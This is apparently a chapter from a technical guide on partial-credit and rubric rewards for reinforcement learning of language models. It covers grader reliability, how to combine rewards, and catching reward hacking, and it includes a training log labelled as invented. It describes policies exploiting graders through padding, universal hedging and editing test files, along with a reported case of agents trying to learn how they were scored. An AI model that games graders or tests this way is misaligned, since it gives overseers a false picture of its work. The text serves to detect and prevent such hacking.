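Wang and colleagues use a different formula in *OPD Before RL*, which adds up the signed weights and divides by the sum of the positive ones. A response that says nothing then scores 0. For any one rubric, the two formulas differ only by an added constant and a scale factor, so they give identical advantages once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

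Listing faults in advance is also difficult, because a rubric can cover the facts a response should contain but not every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues leave training with extra negative criteria to future work.

### Paying for an admitted gap

A rubric can also reward a model for accurately describing its own mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Its judge gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

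Before this training, a model that had to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call it correct, even when a separate judge easily found mistakes. Shao and colleagues therefore made the assessment part of the reward. After the proof, the model lists any problems and gives itself a score $s'$ on the same scale. If the judge's score is $s$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

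$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1-|s'-s|\right)m$$

Here $m$ is the judge's mark, from 0 to 1, for the written assessment. It depends on whether the listed problems are real and justify the score.

| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound, with a gap | 0.5, gap identified | 0.62 |
| Sound, with a gap | 1, gap denied | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | 0, flaw identified | 0.24 |
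| Fatally flawed | 1, flaw denied | 0 |

The table assumes that an accurate assessment earns $m = 1$. Admitting a gap adds between 0.12 and 0.24 to the reward, and closing it adds another 0.38, so the model is still rewarded for finishing the proof. A deliberately worthless proof that is honestly assessed as 0 earns 0.24. A serious attempt with the same self-assigned score earns at least as much on average, because it might turn out to be right.

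The mark $m$ also discourages false modesty. A judge trained only to predict the right score can invent faults and still be rewarded, so Shao and colleagues trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real. Training the first judge on these marks as well raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

However, the formula rewards a verdict rather than calibrated confidence, because the distance between two scores is not a proper scoring rule. If a model estimates a 60% chance that its proof is complete and a 40% chance that it is fatally flawed, it does best by giving itself a score of 1. That earns 0.60 on average, while a score of 0.5 earns at most 0.58.

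The trained model's ratings distinguished its better proofs from its worse ones. On problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it rated highest scored well above its average. With extensive search and revision, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. When it could not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

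## Testing whether a grader can award partial marks

A rubric reward works only if the judge can tell a half-right answer from a nearly right one. Before training a policy on a judge's marks, a designer can compare them with human marks. Education researchers have long tested scoring software this way, and since 2025 several groups have done the same for language models that grade physics exams and mathematical proofs.

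### How closely trained markers agree

Human graders often disagree on partial marks, even with a marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts marked 48 attempted proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used in mathematical olympiads. Two experts gave a proof the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Graders for *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons, although their scale had only four levels.

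School exams have the same problem. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that senior examiners in England mark some answers in advance. Exam boards then mix these answers, unlabelled, into each examiner's pile, typically as about 5% of the total. Dickens reports in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* that Ofqual used such checks to estimate that nearly half of English literature pupils did not get the senior examiners' grade on a given paper.

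In a small study, *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors marked ten handwritten exam answers and disagreed most about the middling ones. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for the seven best and worst answers but 0.28 for the three in the middle. Three answers are too few for a reliable estimate, and this measure also falls when the answers are similar in quality. But when the instructors marked ten other answers against a checklist of specific steps, agreement on the middling ones was 0.89.

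These disagreements limit how closely we should expect an automated grader to match a human marker. Suppose two markers each give the right mark 76% of the time and rarely give the same wrong mark. They would agree on about 0.76², or 58%, of answers. A grader that was always right would match either marker on only 76% of answers, so it could reach 90% only by copying some of that marker's mistakes. A fairer target is the agreement between two trained people on the same answers.

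### What an overall figure can hide

Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same mark from both markers. It treats a difference of one point like a difference of seven. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises large differences more heavily and corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that got mark $i$ from one marker and $j$ from the other. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the second marker's marks were shuffled at random among the answers, and $N$ is the number of possible marks. Kappa is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two markers' marks to the average expected after shuffling. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable minimum for automated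 scoring in general education, and their experts reached 0.76.

In the table, a person and a grader have marked 100 answers to the tank problem out of 4.

| Person's mark | Answers | Grader's mark | Exact agreement | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0% | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 80% | 0.8 on average |

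After shuffling, the average squared difference would be 6.8, so kappa is 1 − 0.8/6.8, or 0.88. The grader's average error is zero. The grader looks excellent by all three measures, but it ranks the partially correct answers in exactly the wrong order. Kappa for those 20 answers alone is −1. If every response in a GRPO group deserved 1 or 3, training on this grader would favour the responses that deserved 1.

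### Where language models lose accuracy

Real graders show a milder form of this pattern. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied 304 answers by high-school students to two biology questions, one about smoking and one about anaemia, using the same ten yes-or-no criteria for both. The table shows the average number of criteria on which each marker differed from the main expert, for answers that the expert judged to meet none, five or all ten.

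| Marker | Smoking: 0 | Smoking: 5 | Smoking: 10 | Anaemia: 0 | Anaemia: 5 | Anaemia: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Small model trained on 669 students' answers | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples per criterion | 1.10 | 2.70 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten examples per criterion | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 5.57 | 4.00 | 2.18 |

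The second expert was nearly as consistent in the middle as at the extremes, so it was possible to mark these partial answers. GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on complete answers but misjudged more than two criteria on half-complete ones. Among the models that worked from examples, Claude was the best on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question. A grader that passes a test on one question may therefore fail on a very similar one. The prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, so the other models might have done better with prompts tailored to them.

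*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent exam studies. GPT-5.5 used the official rubrics to mark 7,058 question parts from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and a university quantum mechanics exam. Its total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, and its top five candidates for the national team were also the official top five.

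GPT-5.5 was much less accurate on parts that deserved partial marks than on those that deserved zero or full marks. The researchers ran the grading twice, and in the second round GPT-5.5 gave the official mark on 70% of parts. It matched 80% of the official zeros and 87% of the official full marks. When the official mark was partial, it gave partial credit 86% of the time but the exact mark only 33% of the time, up from 25% in the first round. The parts with partial official marks carried 40% of the available points. The researchers had revised the second round's instructions after studying disagreements on the same scripts, so the improvement might be smaller on a new exam.

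GPT-5.5 tended to mark too generously. It over-marked written conceptual reasoning by an average of 13% of the available marks in the first round and 4% in the second. It sometimes gave credit for plausible symbols or diagrams in answers that deserved no marks. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) also reports mild generosity with partial credit. But in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), which tested six model configurations on a discrete mathematics exam, models given the default prompt sometimes marked valid partial reasoning too harshly. Telling them to be more liberal reduced the average error for every model family. The direction of error depends on the prompt and the task, so it isn't safe to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every mark.

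### What the marking scheme changes

More specific criteria can make a grader much more accurate. One quantum mechanics question in the study by Pathak and colleagues offered one mark for a correct diagram and two for a "detailed mathematical description". GPT-5.5 gave 2 out of 3 to a student who had drawn the wrong kind of diagram, while the official mark was 0.5. The researchers then replaced the two criteria with five specific ones, such as half a mark for showing a rotation by the right angle. On the 40 answers to this question, the average error fell from 1.1 marks to 0.4, and exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%.

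Adding an example can make a grader worse at awarding partial marks. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o their checklist with or without one marked answer that had earned full credit. Without the example, agreement on middling answers among the four instructors and GPT-4o was between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on the model's randomness setting. With it, agreement was between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 marks, but GPT-4o's average with the example was between 3 and 6. The model may have been comparing every answer with a perfect one, though a sample of ten is too small to confirm this.

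The best evidence on reference solutions comes from proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts marked them from 0 to 7. The table shows how two of the six models they tested performed as graders when given different information. Error is the average distance from the expert's mark, and a positive bias means the grader was too generous.

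| Given with the problem and proof | o3: error | o3: bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro: error | Gemini 2.5 Pro: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.11 | +1.50 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 1.91 | +1.29 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.14 | +0.15 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.34 | +0.63 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Every model except o3 did best with the scheme alone, five of the six tested. Combining several runs of the best grader reduced its error to 0.93 points. A single run of o3 came within one point of the expert's mark on 76.5% of proofs, while two experts came within one point of each other on 87.5%.

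### How well graders mark olympiad proofs

Averaging marks before comparing them can produce much higher figures. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 between their automatic grader and human experts. That figure compares the average scores of whole models over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs largely cancel. The grader also had reference solutions and guidelines. On the same researchers' IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 marked proofs, graders had to sort each proof into one of four categories without either aid, and the best model was right 54% of the time. Accuracy on single proofs matters more for a reward, because errors that favour a particular style of answer do not average out over a long training run as random errors can.

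Deciding whether a proof passes is easier than deciding how many marks it deserves. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave five models the reference solutions for 200 of these proofs and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. The models agreed with the human verdict on 79.5% to 87.5% of the proofs. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%.

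Grayzel combined three inexpensive models to grade all 1,000 proofs. When all three had to pass a proof, 85.5% of the passes were correct, and 77.7% of the good proofs passed. With a majority vote, 91.2% of the good proofs passed, but only 74.4% of the passes were correct. The unanimous rule is safer for training because a false positive can reinforce bad work. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so the test doesn't measure whether they can award marks from 2 to 5.

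MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had human experts mark every solution to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). For the 2026 contest, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), three language models marked each proof against a rubric and reconsidered if their marks were too far apart. The project then took the lowest mark, because language models tend to mark too generously. People still reviewed every solution, and they found that small problems in the rubrics' wording had caused much of the disagreement between the human and automatic marks.

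Ospanov and colleagues set a harder test by taking correct proofs and damaging the steps that earned particular marks, so each proof still looked largely sound. None of the 14 models in their main comparison reached a kappa of 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best kappa was 0.53. With a single marking per proof, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average.

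The paper's own method, MABGrader, makes a model argue for each possible mark and then judge how fair those arguments are. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess to 0.34 points, but it hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose kappa was already about 0.66. Even the best graders in these tests were clearly less reliable than a second expert, though newer models may do better.

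### Essays written to fool the scorer

A grader may have more trouble with a writer who is trying to get a high mark than with planted errors. This problem arose decades ago with essay-scoring programs. E-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS, predicts the score a human reader would give from measurable features of the text. Tang and colleagues note that such programs agreed with trained readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other, and that testing organisations used them for major exams such as the GRE.

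In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS explained to writing experts how its e-rater program scored essays, then asked them to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high. The most successful expert wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times.

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator. It takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. Commercial scoring programs, including e-rater, gave these essays high marks.

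ETS added warnings for suspicious essays, such as those with excessive repetition, and in 2018 its researchers described a filter that detects BABEL's output. For the GRE, a human reader also scores each essay. The filters stop known tricks, but they don't enable the program to assess whether an argument is sound. Programs that score short answers for content have had similar weaknesses. In 2020, Ding and colleagues showed that even random letters could fool some of them.

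High agreement on honest essays did not reveal these weaknesses. Among honest students, longer essays with a richer vocabulary tend to be better, so a program that measures length and vocabulary can agree well with readers. That correlation no longer holds when someone writes only for length and vocabulary. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the weak rubric judge had high agreement with the panel before training, but the policy still learned to exploit it.

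### A procedure to follow before training

A designer can test for both ordinary errors and exploits in six steps:

1. Collect answers from the policy that is going to be trained, on many different questions. Have a person mark them until there are enough in each of at least three bands, for worthless, partial and complete answers.
2. Have a second person mark the same answers without seeing the first marks. Use the first person's marks to choose the band and the second's to measure the grader's error. Otherwise, answers that one person happened to overrate will collect in the top band, and an accurate grader will look too harsh there.
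3. In each band, calculate the grader's average error, its average distance from the human mark and its exact agreement. Compare them with the same figures for the two people. Also check how often the grader correctly ranks two partial answers to the same question, since GRPO depends on such comparisons.
4. Add altered answers whose correct marks are known.
5. Have people mark the uncertain cases, such as those where several runs of the grader disagree by more than one point. Include a random sample of the confident ones.
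6. If the grader fails, make the marking scheme more specific and repeat the test on new answers. If it still can't rank partial answers, use it only to separate passes from fails.

The table gives some altered answers for step 4, using the tank rubric from the previous section, with weights of 4, 3 and 3.

| Altered answer | Correct mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| An empty response | 0 |
| "Find the inflow, divide, and state any assumptions," with no working | 0 |
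| The slip that gave 45, plus ten true but trivial lines | 4 |
| The slip that gave 45, plus "All assumptions are clearly stated" | 4 |
| The full conditional answer, with 40 changed to 45 | 7 |

A higher mark on any of these reveals an exploit that training could find. The designer should fix it even if the grader's average agreement is excellent.

Step 5 needs the random sample because a model can be confident in a wrong mark. On the final Olympiad selection papers, GPT-5.5 expressed high confidence in its marks for 1,724 of 1,898 question parts and did not ask for a review of them. Pathak and colleagues found that 87 of these marks, about 5%, were wrong by more than one point.

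### How many answers the test needs

Suppose all marks are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the designer wants to detect an average bias of 5 points. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the grader's mark and the person's, and $b$ the bias. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{b^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{s^2}{b^2}$$

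| Standard deviation of the difference | Answers per band | Answers for three bands |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 71 | 213 |
| 20 points | 126 | 378 |
| 30 points | 283 | 849 |

Ospanov and colleagues' two experts typically differed by the equivalent of about 16 points on this scale. For the best automatic graders on the same proofs, the difference was nearly 30, so the last row is the safest guide for difficult proofs. For other tasks, a pilot of about 30 answers per band gives a rough value of $s$.

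The formula assumes independent answers, but a grader that misreads a question may mark every answer to it incorrectly. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same question, the designer needs 1.9 times as many answers as the formula gives. Using more questions with fewer answers to each reduces the total needed.

Pass-or-fail tests also need large samples. If a grader agrees with people on 85% of 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval extends about five percentage points either side of that figure. In Grayzel's tests, the single model that did best on 200 proofs fell behind another when the sample grew to 1,000.

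The test needs a separate sample size for altered answers. If a grader marks all 60 padded answers correctly, its true failure rate on such answers could still be as high as about 5%, or about 1% if it marks 300 correctly. A policy that samples millions of responses can find an exploit much rarer than 1%.

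## Combining the rewards and catching exploits in training

The reward combines every kind of credit, so raising the credit for one response changes the incentive to give the others, even if the designer has tested each kind separately. A well-balanced reward can still fail in training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the grader overrates.

### When a full attempt pays

Suppose a full success earns 1, a safe partial answer earns $c$, and a failed attempt keeps $d$, perhaps for its sound steps. A model with probability $p$ of success expects $p + (1-p)d$ from a full attempt, so attempting pays only when

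$$p > \frac{c-d}{1-d}$$

This is the abstention threshold again, with the safe partial answer in place of "I don't know". The table uses $c = 0.5$.

| What a failed attempt keeps | Attempt if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | about 17% |
| −1 | 75% |

Credit for sound steps therefore makes a model answer more often, and a penalty for errors makes it abstain more often, even if the credit for a partial answer stays the same. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a colleague then adds 0.4 for sound working, whether or not the answer is right, a right answer earns 1.4 and a wrong one −0.6. This unintentionally lowers the threshold to 30%.

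Letting the model state its confidence also lowers how sure it must be before answering beats taking a safe option worth 0.3. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, an answer without a stated confidence beats the safe option only when the model is more than 65% sure. Under RLCR, an answer with an honest confidence earns $p^2$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, so the threshold falls to about 55%.

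### Ranking the six tank responses

Suppose the drain is equally likely to be open or shut, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The conditional answer is right in both cases and scores 1, ignoring the small penalty for its second branch. A bare "40" scores 1 or −1, which averages 0. "40, and I am 70% sure" scores 0.91 or −0.49, which averages 0.21. The answer of 45 is wrong in both cases, but early in training it might receive 0.4 for its sound steps, for a total of −0.6.

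The other two rewards are matters of judgment. Here the range earns 0.3 and "I don't know" earns 0.1, slightly more than a guess with a 50% chance of being right would earn on average. The table gives the GRPO advantages in the original group of eight, where "7" and "the tank never fills" now earn −1 each.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under the binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40 if the drain is open, 30 if it is shut" | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
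| "Between 30 and 50" | 0.3 | +0.65 | −0.58 |
| "40, and I am 70% sure" | 0.21 | +0.51 | +1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | +0.34 | −0.58 |
| 40 (a lucky guess) | 0 | +0.19 | +1.73 |
| 45 (sound method, arithmetic slip) | −0.6 | −0.73 | −0.58 |

The ranking depends on the drain being equally likely to be open or closed. If 90% of such drains are open, the bare "40" averages 0.8 and moves up to second place.

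The gaps between the rewards matter as well as their order. When a failed attempt has a reward of -1, the model should prefer a full answer to a range if its chance of success is above 65%, and prefer a full answer to "I don't know" if that chance is above 55%. Raising the range's reward to 0.6 would keep the order the same but raise the first threshold to 80%, so a model with a 75% chance of solving a problem would do better to give a range. The temporary 0.4 for sound steps lowers the two thresholds to 56% and 44%, which encourages full attempts while the policy is still learning.

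As the policy improves, these partial rewards do less to reinforce the answers that earn them. Shang and colleagues show that, in their simplified setting, a response whose reward is below the policy's average generally doesn't become more likely. If four of eight responses give the conditional answer and four give the range, the average is 0.65 and training makes the range less common. If none gives the conditional answer, the range may be the best response in the group, and the policy can get stuck giving it.

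### Adding terms or requiring a correct answer

Suppose a judge also scores the working from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.5. The table compares four ways to combine this score with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The last response in the table contains padding that wrongly raises the judge's score.

| Response and working score | Added | Only if the answer is right | Only if the whole group fails | Separate credit (working, answer) |
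|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound working (1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Lucky guess (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| Slip after sound working (0.8) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 or 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| Wrong answer, padded working (1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5, 0 |

Adding the terms preserves credit for the slip but gives even more for the padding. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent that exploited such a sum. Its reward combined overlap with the right answer, support from the retrieved text, and penalties for extra searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Around step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run later collapsed, and doubling the maximum response length didn't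 prevent another collapse.

Verma's remedy multiplies the secondary terms by a gate that opens as the answer improves. If $f$ is the overlap with the right answer and $S$ is the sum of the secondary terms, the reward is

$$R = f + \frac{f}{1+e^{-f}}\,S$$

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploit. In a separate comparison, a run without the gate got worse but did not collapse, so adding the rewards may not fully explain the original failure. A run rewarded only for overlap did collapse, which suggests that the secondary terms were worth keeping.

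Verma's gate also turns off the penalties, so a wrong answer after fifty searches is penalized no more than one after a single search. A designer can avoid this by gating only the bonuses.

Any strict gate also gives no credit for good work that ends in a wrong answer. *StructReward* (2026) uses such a gate, and its weights give a right answer about 1.21 with every reference step and 0.35 with none. A wrong answer earns 0.10 for its format, however good its steps. *CADENCE* (2026) abandoned a similar gate because it gave zero to responses with a correct setup and an arithmetic error. It added credit for answers close to the key, which raised the share of responses with a nonzero reward from about 49% to 55%. Verma warns that on very hard tasks, responses almost never pass the gate, so training gets little signal.

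*CONCUR* (2026) uses a softer rule. When the main score is below one half, it caps the secondary score. Otherwise, the secondary score counts in full. A program that passes 30% of its tests can therefore get at most 0.3 for being concise. This helps only when the main score can take intermediate values, because the rule becomes a strict gate when mathematics answers are scored as simply right or wrong.

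Multiplying two rewards can also protect against a verifier that the policy has learned to fool. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the model must combine numbers to reach a target and return its solution along with the file that tests it. The model can cheat by changing the tests. The researchers trained a second model to distinguish the policy's responses from example solutions, about 10% of which cheated. Let $D$ be the probability the second model gives that a response is one of the examples. A cheating response that passes the verifier receives $1 + D$ if the rewards are added, which is never below 1, but only $D$ if they are multiplied, and $D$ falls towards zero once the second model detects the cheating.

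Multiplying the rewards produced a policy that cheated about 1% of the time. Policies that first imitated the examples and then trained on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a bug-fixing task, where small, human-like edits didn't conflict with passing the tests, adding and multiplying the rewards gave similar results.

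### Limiting where partial credit applies

A designer can give partial credit only in groups where every response is wrong, so that it never competes with full credit. The code in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) has a separate rule for such groups in mathematics, although it also measures the quality of the working in groups that mix right and wrong answers. If at least half of the responses in an all-wrong group pass a quality check on their working and at least one fails, those that pass get 0.75 and the rest get 0.25.

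If a designer uses this rule for all-wrong groups and a plain binary reward for all others, training can encourage or discourage the same work depending on the other samples in the group. If five of eight wrong responses pass the check, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.77. If one of the other three had reached the right answer, those five would lose their partial credit and each get −0.38. Requiring half the group to pass makes the rule less sensitive to a stray error by the judge, but it denies credit to a response that is the only one to find the right method.

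The extra signal may not help either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward for progress on hard mathematics problems, where all the answers in about 89% of groups had the same outcome. Over three runs, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points with the outcome reward alone and fell by an average of 1.7 points with the progress reward added. One bad run accounts for the fall, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no evidence that the progress reward helped. The model that estimated progress solved only 13% of a sample of the problems.

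Such credit may also affect few groups. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found no successes in 18% of its groups of eight, so this rule would have left the other 82% unchanged.

Rewarding each part of the text separately avoids some of these conflicts. DCPO, for example, applied the confidence reward only to the words that stated the confidence. In the tank problem, the correct steps before 45 could earn credit while the final answer earned none. But padding that fools the judge still earns credit. The method also needs clear boundaries between the parts, and it weakens the link between reasoning and result, since steps that lead to a wrong answer may go unpenalized.

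A reasonable starting point is to reward style and good working only when the answer is right, to apply penalties whether or not it is right, and to use separate scoring rules for ranges and conditional answers. Credit for steps in failed attempts can be limited to early training.

### How verifier errors grow under training

A verifier that accepts some wrong responses gives them the same reward as correct ones. If it accepts a share $a$ of responses, and a share $h$ of those are hacks, the policy's accuracy is $a(1-h)$. If $a$ rises from 60% to 80% while $h$ rises from 20% to 50%, the reward increases but accuracy falls from 48% to 40%.

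In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when this happens. In their simplest example, a policy has one right response, one hack and one response that the verifier rejects. The hacks' share grows whenever the hack is more common than the right response, because training strengthens equally rewarded responses in proportion to how often they appear. In a neural network, the result also depends on whether the changes that make right responses more likely also make hacks more likely.

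In their September 2026 simulations, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted responses, acceptance and accuracy both rose throughout the run. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. This agrees with a theorem from Shang and colleagues that misplaced rewards have little effect over a limited period if the policy rarely produces the affected responses.

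Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt included a hint in which only that pair was correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test questions had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Before these rounds, the researchers had deliberately taught the model to copy the hint, and more than half of the accepted responses were already hacks when GRPO began. The experiment shows how far an existing exploit can spread, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how common the exploit was at the start.

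They also prove that, in general, the training record alone can't reveal hacks. If the verifier gives a hack and a right answer the same reward, the record doesn't show which is which, so detecting the hack requires outside information.

In their experiment, the researchers could counter hacking by checking only a fraction of the accepted responses. They used the hacks they found to estimate which weight changes made hacking more likely, then adjusted training to oppose those changes. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter, or about 72 responses per run. These checks were always accurate, whereas human markers would make some mistakes.

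### Errors that work on many questions

In *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026), Li, Pandey and Chen studied which verifier errors training amplifies, using a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier errors constant.

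Under GRPO, the probability that a rewarded answer was wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by about 66 points when all 64 problems shared the same one. The problems share the model's weights, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others. Training on problems where the verifier rejects that answer makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the pattern disappeared.

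They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. But changing the learning rate could also reverse the effect, and at the highest rates even isolated errors spread. No one has yet tested the result on a full-sized language model.

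If it holds there, a wrong answer key for one question matters less than a trick that works on most questions. Many exploits of partial credit work this broadly, including abstaining on everything, adding "possibly" to every claim or stating that all assumptions are clear. A designer with limited time should fix these first.

### Checks and stopping rules

Testing a grader before training can't replace checks during the run. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and found that the reward models' accuracy poorly predicted how much the language models improved. Even the researchers' improved accuracy measures had correlations below 0.4 with the gains.

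The table lists checks to run on saved checkpoints, perhaps every 100 steps. Its limits are suggested starting points, and a pilot run can help adjust them.

| Check | Stop when |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 500 held-out questions with trusted answers | It is at least 5 points below its best at two checks in a row while the reward rises |
| Shares of abstentions, hedges and conditions on questions that need none | Any of them rises more than 10 points above its starting level |
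| Median length, and the number of claims or candidates | Either doubles with no gain in accuracy |
| A second grader's marks on at least 200 of the same responses | The gap between the graders' averages grows by more than 0.1 from its starting value at two checks in a row |
| Hand marking of 50 newly rewarded responses | More than five didn't deserve the reward |

The held-out set has to be large. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. One model scored 66.7% on the small TriviaQA set but 55.6% on 500 questions, where the margin is at most about 4.4 points.

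An agent's behaviour can also change without affecting its accuracy. Verma describes two agents with the same score, one that searched for answers and one that guessed from memory. To detect changes in abstentions, hedges and conditions, the designer needs one set of questions that the starting policy usually answers correctly and another set that are ambiguous or unanswerable. Conditional answers should become more common on the ambiguous questions, but not on the others.

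The second grader should be a different model with different instructions and sometimes mark without the rubric. The rewording test used for process reward models can help show whether high marks depend on style.

Hand marking should concentrate on questions where the current checkpoint earns much more reward than the previous one. This resembles the exploitation rate for rubrics, but with people as the judges. A random sample would also include older and deserved rewards, making a new exploit harder to detect. Yoon and colleagues found that training on constraints lowered answer quality by 1.55 points overall on a ten-point scale, but by 2.05 points on prompts where the model had newly learned to pass the checker. If 20% of newly rewarded responses don't deserve their reward, a sample of 50 will exceed the limit of five undeserved rewards about 95% of the time, compared with about 4% of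 the time if only 5% don't deserve it.

When a check fails, the designer should read the responses, correct the reward and restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread. Continuing from the latest checkpoint would give hacks a larger starting share, and simulations by Moya and colleagues found that this made recovery less likely. The policy should also have no access to answer keys or grading code, because METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents involved in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

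### An invented training log

The following log is invented. The training reward is 1 for a plain right answer and 0.8 for a conditional answer if any branch matches the key, with no penalty for extra branches. All 500 held-out questions are fully specified, so none needs a conditional answer. The reward column shows the training reward on these questions, and accuracy counts only responses that commit to the right answer. The last column shows how many of 50 rewards new since the previous check were undeserved.

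| Step | Reward | Accuracy | Conditional answers | Median words | Second grader | Undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 41% | 2% | 120 | 0.41 | n/a |
| 100 | 0.50 | 48% | 3% | 125 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 53% | 6% | 130 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.64 | 52% | 19% | 165 | 0.53 | 14 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 46% | 44% | 230 | 0.47 | 31 |

At step 300, the reward is still rising and accuracy has fallen only one point, which could be chance. But conditional answers are up 17 points from the start, and 14 of the 50 newly rewarded responses didn't deserve their reward. Either result is enough to stop the run. Without these two checks, the run would have continued to step 400, by which point accuracy had fallen seven points.

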